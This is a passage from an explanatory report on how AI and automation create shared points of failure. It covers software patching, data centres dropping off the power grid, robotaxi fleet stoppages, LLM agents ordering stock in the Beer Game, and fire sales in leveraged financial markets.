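Restricting access to the strongest models gives defenders a head start. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also announced Project Glasswing, an alliance with other companies to test security, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. How long the head start lasts depends partly on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, lag behind the leading models. AISI found that open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks. The gap was smaller for two newer ones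 it tested in 2026.

A head start helps only if organisations use it to fix their systems. After the Zero Energy results, Haigh advised them to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", and to disconnect old systems that they cannot patch or monitor. A cloud company with good automatic updates may manage this, but it is much harder for a hospital that needs the manufacturer's approval for every change to a scanner, or for a factory that would have to stop production.

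Faster patching also creates more chances for a mistake like CrowdStrike's. Suppose each patch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping a firm's systems. A firm that installs 100 patches a year has about a 10% chance of at least one failure. If AI finds ten times as many flaws and the firm installs 1,000 patches, the chance rises to 63%. Hurried testing would raise the chance further. A faulty patch for widely used software could also stop thousands of firms at once, as the Falcon update did.

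Releasing patches in stages limits this danger but leaves most computers exposed for longer. Suppose a supplier sends a patch to 1% of its customers, waits four hours to check for faults, and then sends it to the rest. The wait saves 99% of customers from a crash if the patch is faulty, but leaves them unprotected if attackers strike in the meantime. When a crash and a break-in do about the same harm, waiting is worthwhile only if a fault is more likely than an attack during the wait. If the chance of a fault is one in a thousand, waiting makes sense when the supplier expects attackers to take weeks, but probably not when it expects them within hours.

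AI could make this choice easier by improving the tests before release. A single test that checked for a specific value in the 21st field would have exposed the Falcon fault, and CrowdStrike now tests every field this way. AI could write thousands of such tests in the time a person takes to write a few. CrowdStrike also now releases its detection rules in stages and lets customers decide when to receive them. A hospital can wait until others have tried a new rule, but in the meantime it may be hit by the attack the rule was written to stop.

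## Data centres, automated control and the power grid

A power grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use from one second to the next. Grid operators therefore cannot wait the way a software supplier can when it holds back an update for a few hours while others try it. Data centres have made demand more likely to change suddenly, and better control software lets operators run the grid with less room for error.

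### Frequency, inertia and voltage

American power stations supply alternating current that completes 60 cycles a second. This rate is the grid's frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), and it comes from the rotation of large generators that all turn in step. When customers use more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and frequency falls. A sudden drop in use speeds the generators up and raises the frequency.

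The heavy rotors resist these changes, much as a flywheel does. Engineers call this resistance inertia and describe it with a number H, the number of seconds for which the energy of the spinning rotors could replace the generators' full output. After a sudden imbalance of ΔP between supply and demand, frequency starts to change at

rate = f₀·ΔP/(2·H·S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency and S is the total capacity of the running generators. The spinning rotors hold H × S of energy, and a surplus of power adds ΔP to it every second. The 2 appears because energy grows with the square of speed, so 1% more energy makes a rotor turn only about 0.5% faster.

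Suppose a grid has 100 GW of generators running and H is 4 seconds. If 1.5 GW of demand disappears, frequency starts to rise at 60 × 1.5/(2 × 4 × 100), or about 0.11 Hz per second. With half the inertia it rises twice as fast, and the control systems that reduce the generators' output have half as long to act. Inertia is falling on many grids because solar panels, batteries and most new wind turbines connect through electronics and have no rotor turning in step with the grid. Batteries can make up for some of the lost inertia because they can absorb or supply power within a fraction of a second.

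Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires, and unlike frequency it varies from place to place. A short circuit pulls down the voltage nearby until automatic switches disconnect the faulty line, usually in less than a tenth of a second. When a large customer stops drawing power, local voltage rises. Much equipment disconnects itself when the voltage is too high or too low, because it could otherwise fail.

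### How data centres drop off the grid

A brief dip in voltage that makes lights flicker can crash a computer, so data centres have batteries that take over instantly and generators that start if the problem continues. Switching to batteries keeps the computers running, but the grid suddenly loses the demand of a customer that uses as much power as a town.

On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disappeared this way in Virginia. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards, traces the event to a failed lightning arrestor on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic switches at both ends of the line repeatedly tried to reconnect it, which is routine because many faults clear by themselves, as when a branch touches a line and falls away. This fault was permanent, so voltage dipped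 six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and took the local voltage down to 25–40% of normal.

The grid's protection worked as intended, and utility equipment did not disconnect any of the data centres. But many of them had a control that switches the site to backup power after a set number of voltage dips within a set time, typically three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

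Each control was sensible by itself, but nobody had designed them to work together. According to NERC's timings, there were never more than four dips within a minute, so a control set to trigger at five would not have reacted.

Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, partly because the eastern American grid is several times larger than the one in the example. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC concluded that neither change had threatened the grid, but noted that engineers had always planned for large power stations to fail suddenly, not for so much demand to disappear at once.

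A similar event in February 2025 also removed about 1,500 MW of demand, and one on July 22, 2026 removed about 3,800 MW. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., said the 2026 loss was the largest of its kind it had ever experienced. A mechanical failure took a line in Northern Virginia out of service, and data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage so much that others, using 1,099 MW, disconnected too. These figures are preliminary and add up to slightly more than the overall loss. The first wave was a common-cause failure, and the second was the start of a cascade. Excessive voltage also disconnected one power station after another in the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

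PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, well inside the 30 minutes that NERC's standards allow, and reported no significant harm to reliability. Henry (2026), in *Large Load Risk*, adds that the jump in frequency was visible across the whole eastern grid and that conditions took longer than usual to return to normal. The events show that a large grid can absorb the loss of nearly 4 GW, at least on an ordinary July morning, but not that it could do so when inertia is low or when many power stations cannot reduce their output any further.

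Many data centres disconnected from the grid at once because they have similar equipment and settings. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains that data-centre companies reused the same designs across campuses. Each company chose cautious settings because switching to batteries costs a site almost nothing, whereas losing a rack of servers is expensive. Savalia argues that none of these settings was wrong for the site it protected. The problem arose once data centres used enough power to affect the grid, but the consequences of their sudden disconnection fell on others.

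Ordinary cloud computing uses the same backup equipment, so none of this requires AI. AI matters mainly because it is adding so much demand. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* quotes a PJM forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for 30 GW. Unless the new sites behave differently, they will increase the amount of demand that the grid can lose at once.

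### Chips that pause together

AI training creates a different problem during normal operation. To train a large model, thousands of chips each work on part of a calculation, then stop to exchange results before starting the next part. Because the chips pause together, their total power use falls during each exchange and rises again afterwards. If they served separate customers, they would pause at different times and the changes in power use would largely cancel out.

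Meta trained its Llama 3 models on up to 16,000 chips. In its 2024 paper on the models, it reported that a data centre's power use could change almost instantly by tens of megawatts when all the chips waited for a data exchange to finish, or when a whole job started or stopped. Many newer sites are far larger.

Suppose a campus training an AI model draws 500 MW while its chips compute and 300 MW while they wait, and switches between the two every two seconds. A single 200 MW change barely affects a 100 GW grid. Repeated changes are more dangerous because generators in distant regions naturally swing slightly against one another, often in cycles of one to ten seconds. If the campus's power draw rises and falls at the same rhythm, each pulse can strengthen the swing. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports significant oscillations from computing sites that develop within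 seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

Software can keep power use level by running dummy calculations during the pauses. In the example, this would raise the site's average use by 25%, from 400 MW to 500 MW. Chip makers can also limit how quickly a processor's power use rises and falls, although this may slow training.

On-site storage wastes much less. To hold the campus at a steady 400 MW, a battery would alternately absorb and supply 100 MW for two seconds at a time. It would need to store only about 56 kWh, roughly as much as one electric car, but deliver it with the combined power of 400 powerful roadside car chargers. The cycle would repeat thousands of times a day, so capacitors, which store less energy but tolerate frequent use better, may suit the job. The site's existing backup batteries might not, because they were designed for occasional use.

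### How optimisation uses up headroom

Grid operators leave spare capacity on their lines so that the loss of any one line does not overload the others. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW. If one fails, its flow moves to the other, so together they should carry no more than 1,000 MW when both are working.

The limit on a line depends mainly on heat, because hot metal stretches and the line sags towards trees and buildings. Utilities have traditionally set the limit by assuming hot weather with little wind. With dynamic line ratings, they use weather data or sensors to calculate what the line can safely carry now. On a cool, windy day, each line in the example might carry 1,200 MW, so the operator could send 20% more power over the pair without building new lines.

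If the wind drops, the rating may return to 1,000 MW. If the operator's sensors or forecasts miss the change, it might still be sending 1,200 MW over the pair, and the failure of one line would then overload the other by 20%. The overloaded line would take some minutes to heat up, which usually leaves the operator time to reduce the flow. Dynamic ratings can also prevent overloads by showing when a line can carry less than its fixed limit, as on an unusually hot, still day. The operator could keep the old limit in normal times and save the extra capacity for emergencies, but customers would then pay for more expensive power from elsewhere.

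Some utilities already use dynamic ratings in daily operation. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, has proposed that studies of large new customers consider technologies that let existing lines carry more power, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

AI plays a limited role in choosing which power stations run. Machine learning helps to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, but conventional optimisation software finds the cheapest safe combination of power stations every few minutes, supervised by people who can overrule it. Researchers have trained neural networks to find good schedules much faster, which could help operators test thousands of possible failures in advance. Giving such a network sole control of a large grid is still only a proposal.

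Better forecasts let grid operators keep fewer power stations in reserve, just as they let firms hold less safety stock. This is reasonable if the reserve exists to cover errors in the weather forecast. But the loss of demand in July 2026 depended on the settings of private protection equipment, which better weather forecasts don't help predict. An operator who reduces reserves because forecasts have improved therefore needs a separate estimate of how much demand could suddenly disappear.

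### Flexible demand that moves in step

Customers who can shift their electricity use give the grid another kind of buffer. A car that needs four hours of charging overnight can charge during windy hours, and a data centre can postpone some of its computing. The grid then needs fewer power stations that run for only a few days a year.

Shifting demand can destabilise the grid if everyone does it at the same moment. Suppose a million cars each charge at 7 kW, and their software starts charging when a cheap rate begins at midnight. Demand jumps by 7 GW, and frequency on the 100 GW grid starts to fall by about 0.5 Hz per second. Unless power stations or batteries respond first, it reaches 59.5 Hz in about a second, which is around the level at which many American grids start to disconnect customers automatically. If the price changes in response to demand, the cars may also all stop charging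 when the price rises and start again when it falls.

Randomness solves much of the problem, as it does when AI purchasing systems all pick the same supplier. Since 2022, Britain has required new home chargers to wait a random period of up to ten minutes by default. If the million cars start at random times over ten minutes, demand grows by less than 12 MW each second, which power stations can follow easily. Batteries pose a similar risk if they all switch fully on or off at the same frequency. A battery that changes its output gradually as frequency moves away from normal is much less likely to cause a jolt.

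SPP has proposed a service under which it would cut large customers' power to zero when the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour. An instruction from the operator is safer than letting each customer's software react to the price, because the operator knows how much load will drop and can reduce it in steps.

AI trading programs could also synchronise when batteries charge and discharge if they act on the same forecasts. In November 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, published its first compliance guidance on AI in energy trading. Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) explains that firms remain responsible for their AI's trades and should regularly test and audit its strategies. The guidance focuses on market manipulation, so it offers less protection when many programs make the same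 legitimate trade.

### The new rules for data centres

Ride-through is the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) sets out PJM's proposed rule for large computing sites. During a deep voltage dip, a site could cut its use of grid power as far as it needed to, but would have to return to more than 90% of its earlier use within two seconds of the voltage recovering.

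This is a sensible compromise because batteries can still protect the computers during the dip. It would rule out a control that keeps a site off the grid until someone arrives to reconnect it. It would also be difficult for sites that rely on a flywheel and diesel engine, which typically need a person to switch them back to the grid.

| Rule | Main requirement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
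| ERCOT (Texas) | Ride through set disturbances, then return to over 90% of earlier use within two seconds | In force since August 1, with exemptions for many older projects |
| PJM | Similar to ERCOT's | Filed with FERC in November |
| MISO (much of the Midwest and South) | Similar, but with recovery within one second | Draft in September |
| NERC's first standards | Share data and models, follow operators' instructions, coordinate protection settings | Submitted to FERC in November |
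| NERC's ride-through standard | Minimum national requirements | Expected in 2027 |

ERCOT, which nearly lost the whole Texas grid in the winter crisis of 2021, was the first of these operators to put its rule into force. Henry reports that a draft NERC white paper recommends the rule as the starting point for a national standard. But it exempts sites that were running or approved to connect by November 14, 2025, and many that had signed connection agreements by then. ERCOT will not fully enforce one part of it until 2028. PJM's draft wording from September (PJM, 2026) would also cover existing sites that grow to 50 MW or more, but treats projects already under way separately. The rules will therefore affect future data centres more than those that have already dropped off the grid.

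Some utilities set their own rules, which vary widely. Dominion, the utility in Northern Virginia, requires sites to ride through at least six attempts to reconnect a line, each lasting 50 to 70 milliseconds. This closely matches the 2024 event. AEP, another utility in PJM's area, requires sites to ride through only two consecutive voltage disturbances. Most of the load lost in 2024 disconnected at the third disturbance, so AEP's minimum would not have prevented that loss.

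NERC's first three national standards would cover connection studies, communication with grid operators, and protection and monitoring (Mali, 2026, *Reliability Compliance Update*), but they do not set ride-through limits. They would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100,000 volts or more, as Walton (2026) reported in October in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. NERC submitted its proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Until FERC approves them, the main national measure is an alert that NERC issued in May with seven "essential actions". These actions are not mandatory, and firms face no penalty for ignoring them (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations*).

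Wind and solar farms once caused the same problem by disconnecting during minor disturbances. PJM and its members agreed on voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, and mandatory standards eventually followed. Savalia expects the same for data centres. He accepts that compliance will be costly. Some sites need only new settings, but others need design changes that take years, and some existing equipment cannot ride through disturbances at all.

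Planners can encourage companies to share their settings by making pessimistic assumptions about those that don't. Savalia describes ERCOT guidance under which planners who doubt a site's settings should assume that it disconnects if voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. A company that can prove its site performs better than this gets a more favourable study.

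Rules on how quickly data centres may change their power use are less advanced. PJM plans to develop limits in early 2027. These matter during training and also after a disturbance, when several gigawatts of demand returning at once can upset the grid as much as their loss did. The limits will need to let a site that has just ridden through a fault return within seconds, but require one that has spent hours on backup power to return gradually.

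Connection agreements can also make data centres' backup power useful in a shortage. PJM has proposed letting customers connect sooner if they agree to reduce their use within five minutes when told to. Holland & Knight report that a customer would lose the service for 120 days the first time it failed to comply, and permanently the second time. In October, FERC rejected an earlier PJM plan for such cuts, partly because it would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. The same month, during unusually warm weather, a federal emergency order allowed PJM to call on backup generators as one of its last resorts. The government estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation, though diesel generators pollute and can run only as long as their fuel lasts.

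## Automated warehouses, vehicles and factories

Robots and driverless vehicles need electricity, instructions, data connections, maps and people who can help when the software can't handle a situation. If one of these fails, hundreds of machines may stop even though none of them is broken.

### From forecast to delivery

In a highly automated supermarket chain, software predicts how much milk each district will buy next week and orders it from a dairy. When a customer buys a carton, the warehouse system sends a robot to fetch it. Another program assigns the carton to a driverless vehicle and plans the route. If the vehicle meets something it cannot interpret, it sends a request for help to a person in a remote control room. The sale then feeds into the next forecast. Each of these steps runs automatically somewhere today, but few companies have joined them all.

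Automated warehouses, vehicles and factories may involve thousands of machines, but these machines rely on a few shared systems. A failure can stop work in seconds or take weeks to have much effect.

| Shared system | What happens when it fails | How soon work suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet software | Every machine with the same version may stop or make the same mistake | Seconds |
| Data connection | Machines cannot receive new tasks or ask for help | Seconds to minutes |
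| Remote assistance | Vehicles that are unsure wait where they are and may block others | Minutes |
| Charging | Machines stop as their batteries run down | Hours |
| Maps | Vehicles may enter closed roads or avoid open ones | When a road changes |
| Spare parts | Broken machines stay broken, so the fleet shrinks | Weeks |

### Robotaxis that stop together

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm its decision. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

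*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to state regulators, gives a fuller account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on, but someone had to retrieve a car at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the two and a half hours on hold. Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m., but reports of trouble to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. The company resumed service the next day.

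In an invented example, 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and ten people answer the requests, which take a minute each. The cars make 400 requests an hour and the staff can handle 600, so waits are short. Then a power cut makes every moving car ask three times as often. A queue grows until only 400 cars are still driving. Those cars make 600 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can handle, so the queue stops growing, and the other 400 cars each wait about 40 minutes. To clear the queue, the company would have to more than double its staff or cut the requests per moving car by more than half.

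A small team can normally support a large fleet because cars need help at different times, but in a citywide power cut many cars need it at once. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that staff may need to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

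Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It would not tell city officials how many remote workers it has for each car, so outsiders cannot judge how well it would cope with an earthquake. Extra remote workers cannot help a car that has no way to reach them, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks.

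A robotaxi failure in Wuhan, China, seems to have started within the fleet itself. On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu stopped on the roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic on both sides. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system malfunction", which they did not explain, and reported no injuries, though Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions. Baidu had at least several hundred cars in the city, so the fault may not have reached all of them.

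Stopping is often the safest response for a single faulty self-driving car, but it is much less safe when a hundred cars stop on busy roads. Data centres in Virginia caused a similar problem when many of them switched to battery power at once.

A shared fault can also leave cars moving when they should stop. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The company paused motorway rides across the United States while it updated the software, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Another recall that year came after a car encountered a flooded road in San Antonio.

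SlashGear reports that on July 4, 2026, crowds and closed roads trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco for so long that some batteries ran flat. Tow trucks had to remove some of the cars. In a larger emergency, the trucks might have had to wait behind the traffic those cars were blocking.

### Fires and cyberattacks

A stopped warehouse or factory is harder to work around than a stopped car, which a tow truck can move. The British online supermarket Ocado uses robots that travel on a grid above stacked crates of groceries. On July 16, 2021, three of them collided at its warehouse in Erith, London, and started a fire. The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, according to ITPro's *Ocado bot collision causes warehouse fire*, but about 800 workers had to leave and Ocado cancelled thousands of orders. The Grocer reported that other Ocado sites took over some of the work.

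An earlier fire, in February 2019, did far more damage. A fault in a battery charging unit set a robot alight at Ocado's warehouse in Andover. The fire burned for four days, and the site was still closed two years later. The warehouse had provided 10% of Ocado's capacity, but Retail Insight Network puts the effect on that quarter's sales at only 1.2%. The fire affected only part of the quarter, and Ocado's other warehouses probably filled some of the orders, an option that a company with a single warehouse would not have had.

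A cyberattack forced Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, to stop production for five weeks from September 1, 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that assesses major cyberattacks, estimated the cost to Britain at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion), according to ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack*. The centre considered it the most economically damaging cyberattack in British history.

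The attack stopped factories even though it may have done little harm to the machines inside them. A factory with working robots still cannot build cars if it cannot order, track or pay for parts. The cybersecurity news site teiss quotes the centre's warning that the loss could be higher if the attack had significantly affected operational technology, the systems that control machinery. More than three weeks after production stopped, Jaguar Land Rover's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) described work to restore invoicing, clear a backlog of supplier payments and bring a parts distribution centre back to full operation.

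About 5,000 businesses suffered losses, and JLR bore over half the cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The other businesses lost less than £190,000 each on average, but a small supplier that made parts only for JLR would have lost far more than a large one with other customers. In Elliott and colleagues' model of supply chains, failures spread from suppliers to customers. At JLR the damage also spread from customer to suppliers, as suppliers whose own factories were working lost their main buyer. JLR restarted in stages from early October, with help from a loan guarantee, and the centre did not expect a full recovery until January 2026.

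### Why orders swing more than sales

When a large factory stops or restarts, its orders to suppliers fall or jump, and the suppliers change their own orders in turn. These changes often grow at each step up the supply chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

Suppose customers buy 100 cases of beer a week. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each keep enough stock for one week at their latest sales rate. Orders and deliveries are immediate. Then customers start buying 110 cases a week. The retailer orders 110 to replace what it sold and 10 more to raise its stock, or 120 in all. The wholesaler's sales rise by 20, so it orders 120 to replace what it sold and 20 more for stock, or 140 in all.

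| | Before | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Retailer orders | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 180 | 60 |
| Factory makes | 100 | 260 | 0 |

A 10% increase in sales makes the factory more than double its output and then stop, even though nobody panics or miscalculates. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) notes that people often make such swings worse by hoarding and overreacting.

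Sharing sales data greatly reduces the swings in orders. If every firm based its stock target on what customers bought instead of on the orders it received, the factory would make only 150 cases in the first week, and all orders would settle at 110 in the second. Smaller stocks also reduce the swings. If each firm kept half a week's stock, the factory's output would peak at about 151 cases, even without shared sales data. Cutting stock can make orders steadier, but it leaves less protection against a missed delivery.

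### AI agents in the Beer Game

Business schools have taught the bullwhip effect since the 1960s with the Beer Game, in which four players take the roles in the example. Deliveries typically take two weeks, players cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Players pay for the stock they hold and for orders they cannot fill on time. Many forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received, so they order it again.

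In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with copies of a language model and compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Older models did much worse than the students, but costs were 33% lower on average with GPT-5 mini and 77% lower with Qwen-3 4B, a small Chinese model. The best setup, which added a spending limit and selected information from elsewhere in the chain, had costs 80% lower than the students'.

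Results differed widely between games, which the averages do not show. The table shows results from 30 games of 25 weeks each, all with the same customer demand. Variation is the standard deviation of the cost divided by the average cost.

| Model | Average cost | Variation between games | Most expensive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
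| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than the student teams' average, so a firm could do well with this agent for months and then have a very bad quarter. The retailer's orders barely differed between games, but the differences were larger for firms closer to the factory, and they grew at each firm as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip". It appeared even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the agents themselves were creating the variation.

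Asking the model the same question 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer did not help. Long and colleagues explain that the model had no stable rule for managing stock. It overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected deliveries already on the way, and repeated answers reproduced the same mistakes.

Giving the agents more information did not always help. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week reduced costs for all four models tested, by 7% to 38%. Adding five weeks of sales history helped GPT-4o mini, an older model, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current week's sales alone. Information about stock and deliveries elsewhere in the supply chain often increased the swings.

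Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and learns from the results, worked best. It succeeded when one shared model learned from games played in all four roles. That model's average cost fell by 40%, and its most expensive game cost less than the untrained model's average. When each firm's agent trained separately on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

That failure matters because real retailers and factories are usually separate companies with little reason to tell each other their costs. The most effective training may therefore be hardest to arrange where it would help most. A large company that owns several stages of its supply chain could arrange this training more easily.

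A spending limit doesn't require this cooperation. In one test, limiting each agent's spending to twice total customer demand cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and the cost of its most expensive game by 45%. In an earlier test in the same paper, the saving for that model was only 3%. The researchers also knew total demand in advance, whereas a real firm has to guess, and a limit that prevents overspending may also prevent a sensible response to a real surge in demand.

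The game simplifies the supply chain to one product and one firm at each stage, and the models tested are well behind the best of late 2026. Newer models may order more steadily, since the better models in the experiment generally did. Unstable ordering also may not be a systemic risk unless a single event, such as a port closure, makes many similar agents overreact together.

### Parts and repairs

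Robots wear out one at a time, and a fleet keeps working only if someone can replace worn parts. Most robots need computer chips, lithium-ion batteries and motors with rare-earth magnets. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. China makes about nine tenths of rare-earth magnets and roughly three quarters of lithium-ion battery cells. After China restricted exports of several rare earths and magnets in April 2025, some carmakers outside China paused production within weeks.

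An existing fleet would shrink slowly in such a shortage. Suppose 2% of a company's robots need a new motor each month and the company has a three-month supply of spares. A year after supplies stop, about 83% of its robots would still be working. That gives the company time to find another supplier, but building a new magnet factory and securing its raw materials can take years. A company that planned to expand its fleet would have trouble much sooner, because new robots need the same parts.

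Human technicians still do most robot repairs. If robots took over that work, recovery from a failure would depend partly on which machines broke. Suppose 1,000 warehouse robots depend on ten repair robots. Each day, 2% of the working warehouse robots break, and each repair robot can fix three machines. Normally, 20 robots break each day and the repair robots can fix 30. Then a faulty update breaks 40% of each kind. If the share of repair robots in working order rises only as fast as the share of warehouse robots, full recovery takes about 51 days. If the repair robots fix one another first, it takes about 30. If the update breaks all ten repair robots, recovery can't start until people fix at least one of them.

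### Working through labour shortages

Automation also removes some causes of failure. In 2021 a shortage of lorry drivers disrupted fuel deliveries in Britain, and panic buying then emptied many petrol stations. Driverless lorries could have kept more fuel moving. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries whose workforces are ageing faster adopt more industrial robots. This suggests that firms use robots where workers are becoming scarce, although a gradual shortage like this one is easier to prepare for than a sudden one.

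Robots may also have fewer accidents. Waymo claims, according to SlashGear, that its cars have fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The figures are the company's own, and a lower accident rate on ordinary days does not rule out a mass stoppage like the one in San Francisco.

Automation makes a warehouse less vulnerable to staff shortages but more vulnerable to robot faults. If flu keeps 30% of staff at home, a warehouse where people do all the picking loses about 30% of its output, while one where robots do 90% of the picking loses about 3%. A fault that stops every robot has no effect on the first warehouse but cuts the second's output by 90%.

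## AI in markets, lending and payments

In finance, one firm's trouble often hurts its rivals directly, because selling investments to raise cash lowers the value of what the others own. Rival warehouses, by contrast, can gain when a fault stops one warehouse's robots, because they can fill its orders. AI could worsen the losses in finance if it leads many firms to sell at once, or faster than buyers can respond.

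### How a fire sale works

Leverage means investing with borrowed money. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own capital and borrows $900 million, so it holds $1 billion of bonds. Its leverage is 10 to 1, the most its lenders allow. If the bonds fall by 2%, to $980 million, the fund loses $20 million. With $80 million of capital left, it can hold at most $800 million of bonds, so it has to sell $180 million worth, nine times what it lost.

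Those sales lower the price again, which forces the fund to sell more. This cycle is called a fire sale, and its size depends on how many other funds are in the same position. In the table, every $100 million of sales is assumed to lower the price by 0.1%.

| Identical funds | Total fall in price after an initial 2% fall | Capital each fund loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 22% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 51% |
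| 20 | 17% | 90% |

With ten funds, a 1% fall in price forces sales that lower it by another 0.9%, so the cycle fades from the start. With twenty funds, the same fall leads to another of 1.8%, so each of the first few falls is larger than the one before. The critical threshold, another example of the kind, is about 11 funds.

A fund has slack if it borrows less than its lenders allow. With leverage of 8 to 1, the same fund could absorb a 2.8% fall before reaching the 10-to-1 limit, so the 2% fall would not start a fire sale. But the fund would also earn less in good years. In November 2026, the US Federal Reserve found that hedge fund leverage was at its highest since its records began in 2013 (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*).

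A fire sale of bonds ends when investors with cash decide that the price is a bargain, but they first need time to check that nothing is wrong with the bonds. AI that sells within a second removes this time. If slower selling gave buyers enough time to halve the effect of each sale on the price, sales by twenty funds would lower it by 6.4% instead of 17%. AI could also help buyers spot a bargain sooner, so speed does the most harm when only sellers have it.

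The funds in the table also act alike because they hold the same bonds and follow the same rule. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in a speech on November 16, 2026 that traders who rely on a few similar AI models may react to news in the same way. He added that someone could use false news or fake orders to mislead many similar models at once. Richter (2026) quotes the speech at length in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*.

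### The Flash Crash and trading halts

Simple programs caused a very fast market crash long before today's AI. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, when American share prices were already falling, an investment company used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. These contracts rise and fall in value with the stock market. The company set the program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

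High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. American regulators found that in one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The extra volume made the original program sell faster, although hardly anyone was buying contracts to keep.

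The futures exchange then paused trading automatically for five seconds. Buyers returned and futures prices began to recover, even though the program was still selling, but many individual shares kept falling. The Dow Jones index reached a low about 9% below its previous close, and some shares briefly traded for a cent before prices recovered. How much the program contributed is still disputed. The exchange argued that the program's orders were too small to explain the crash, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders.

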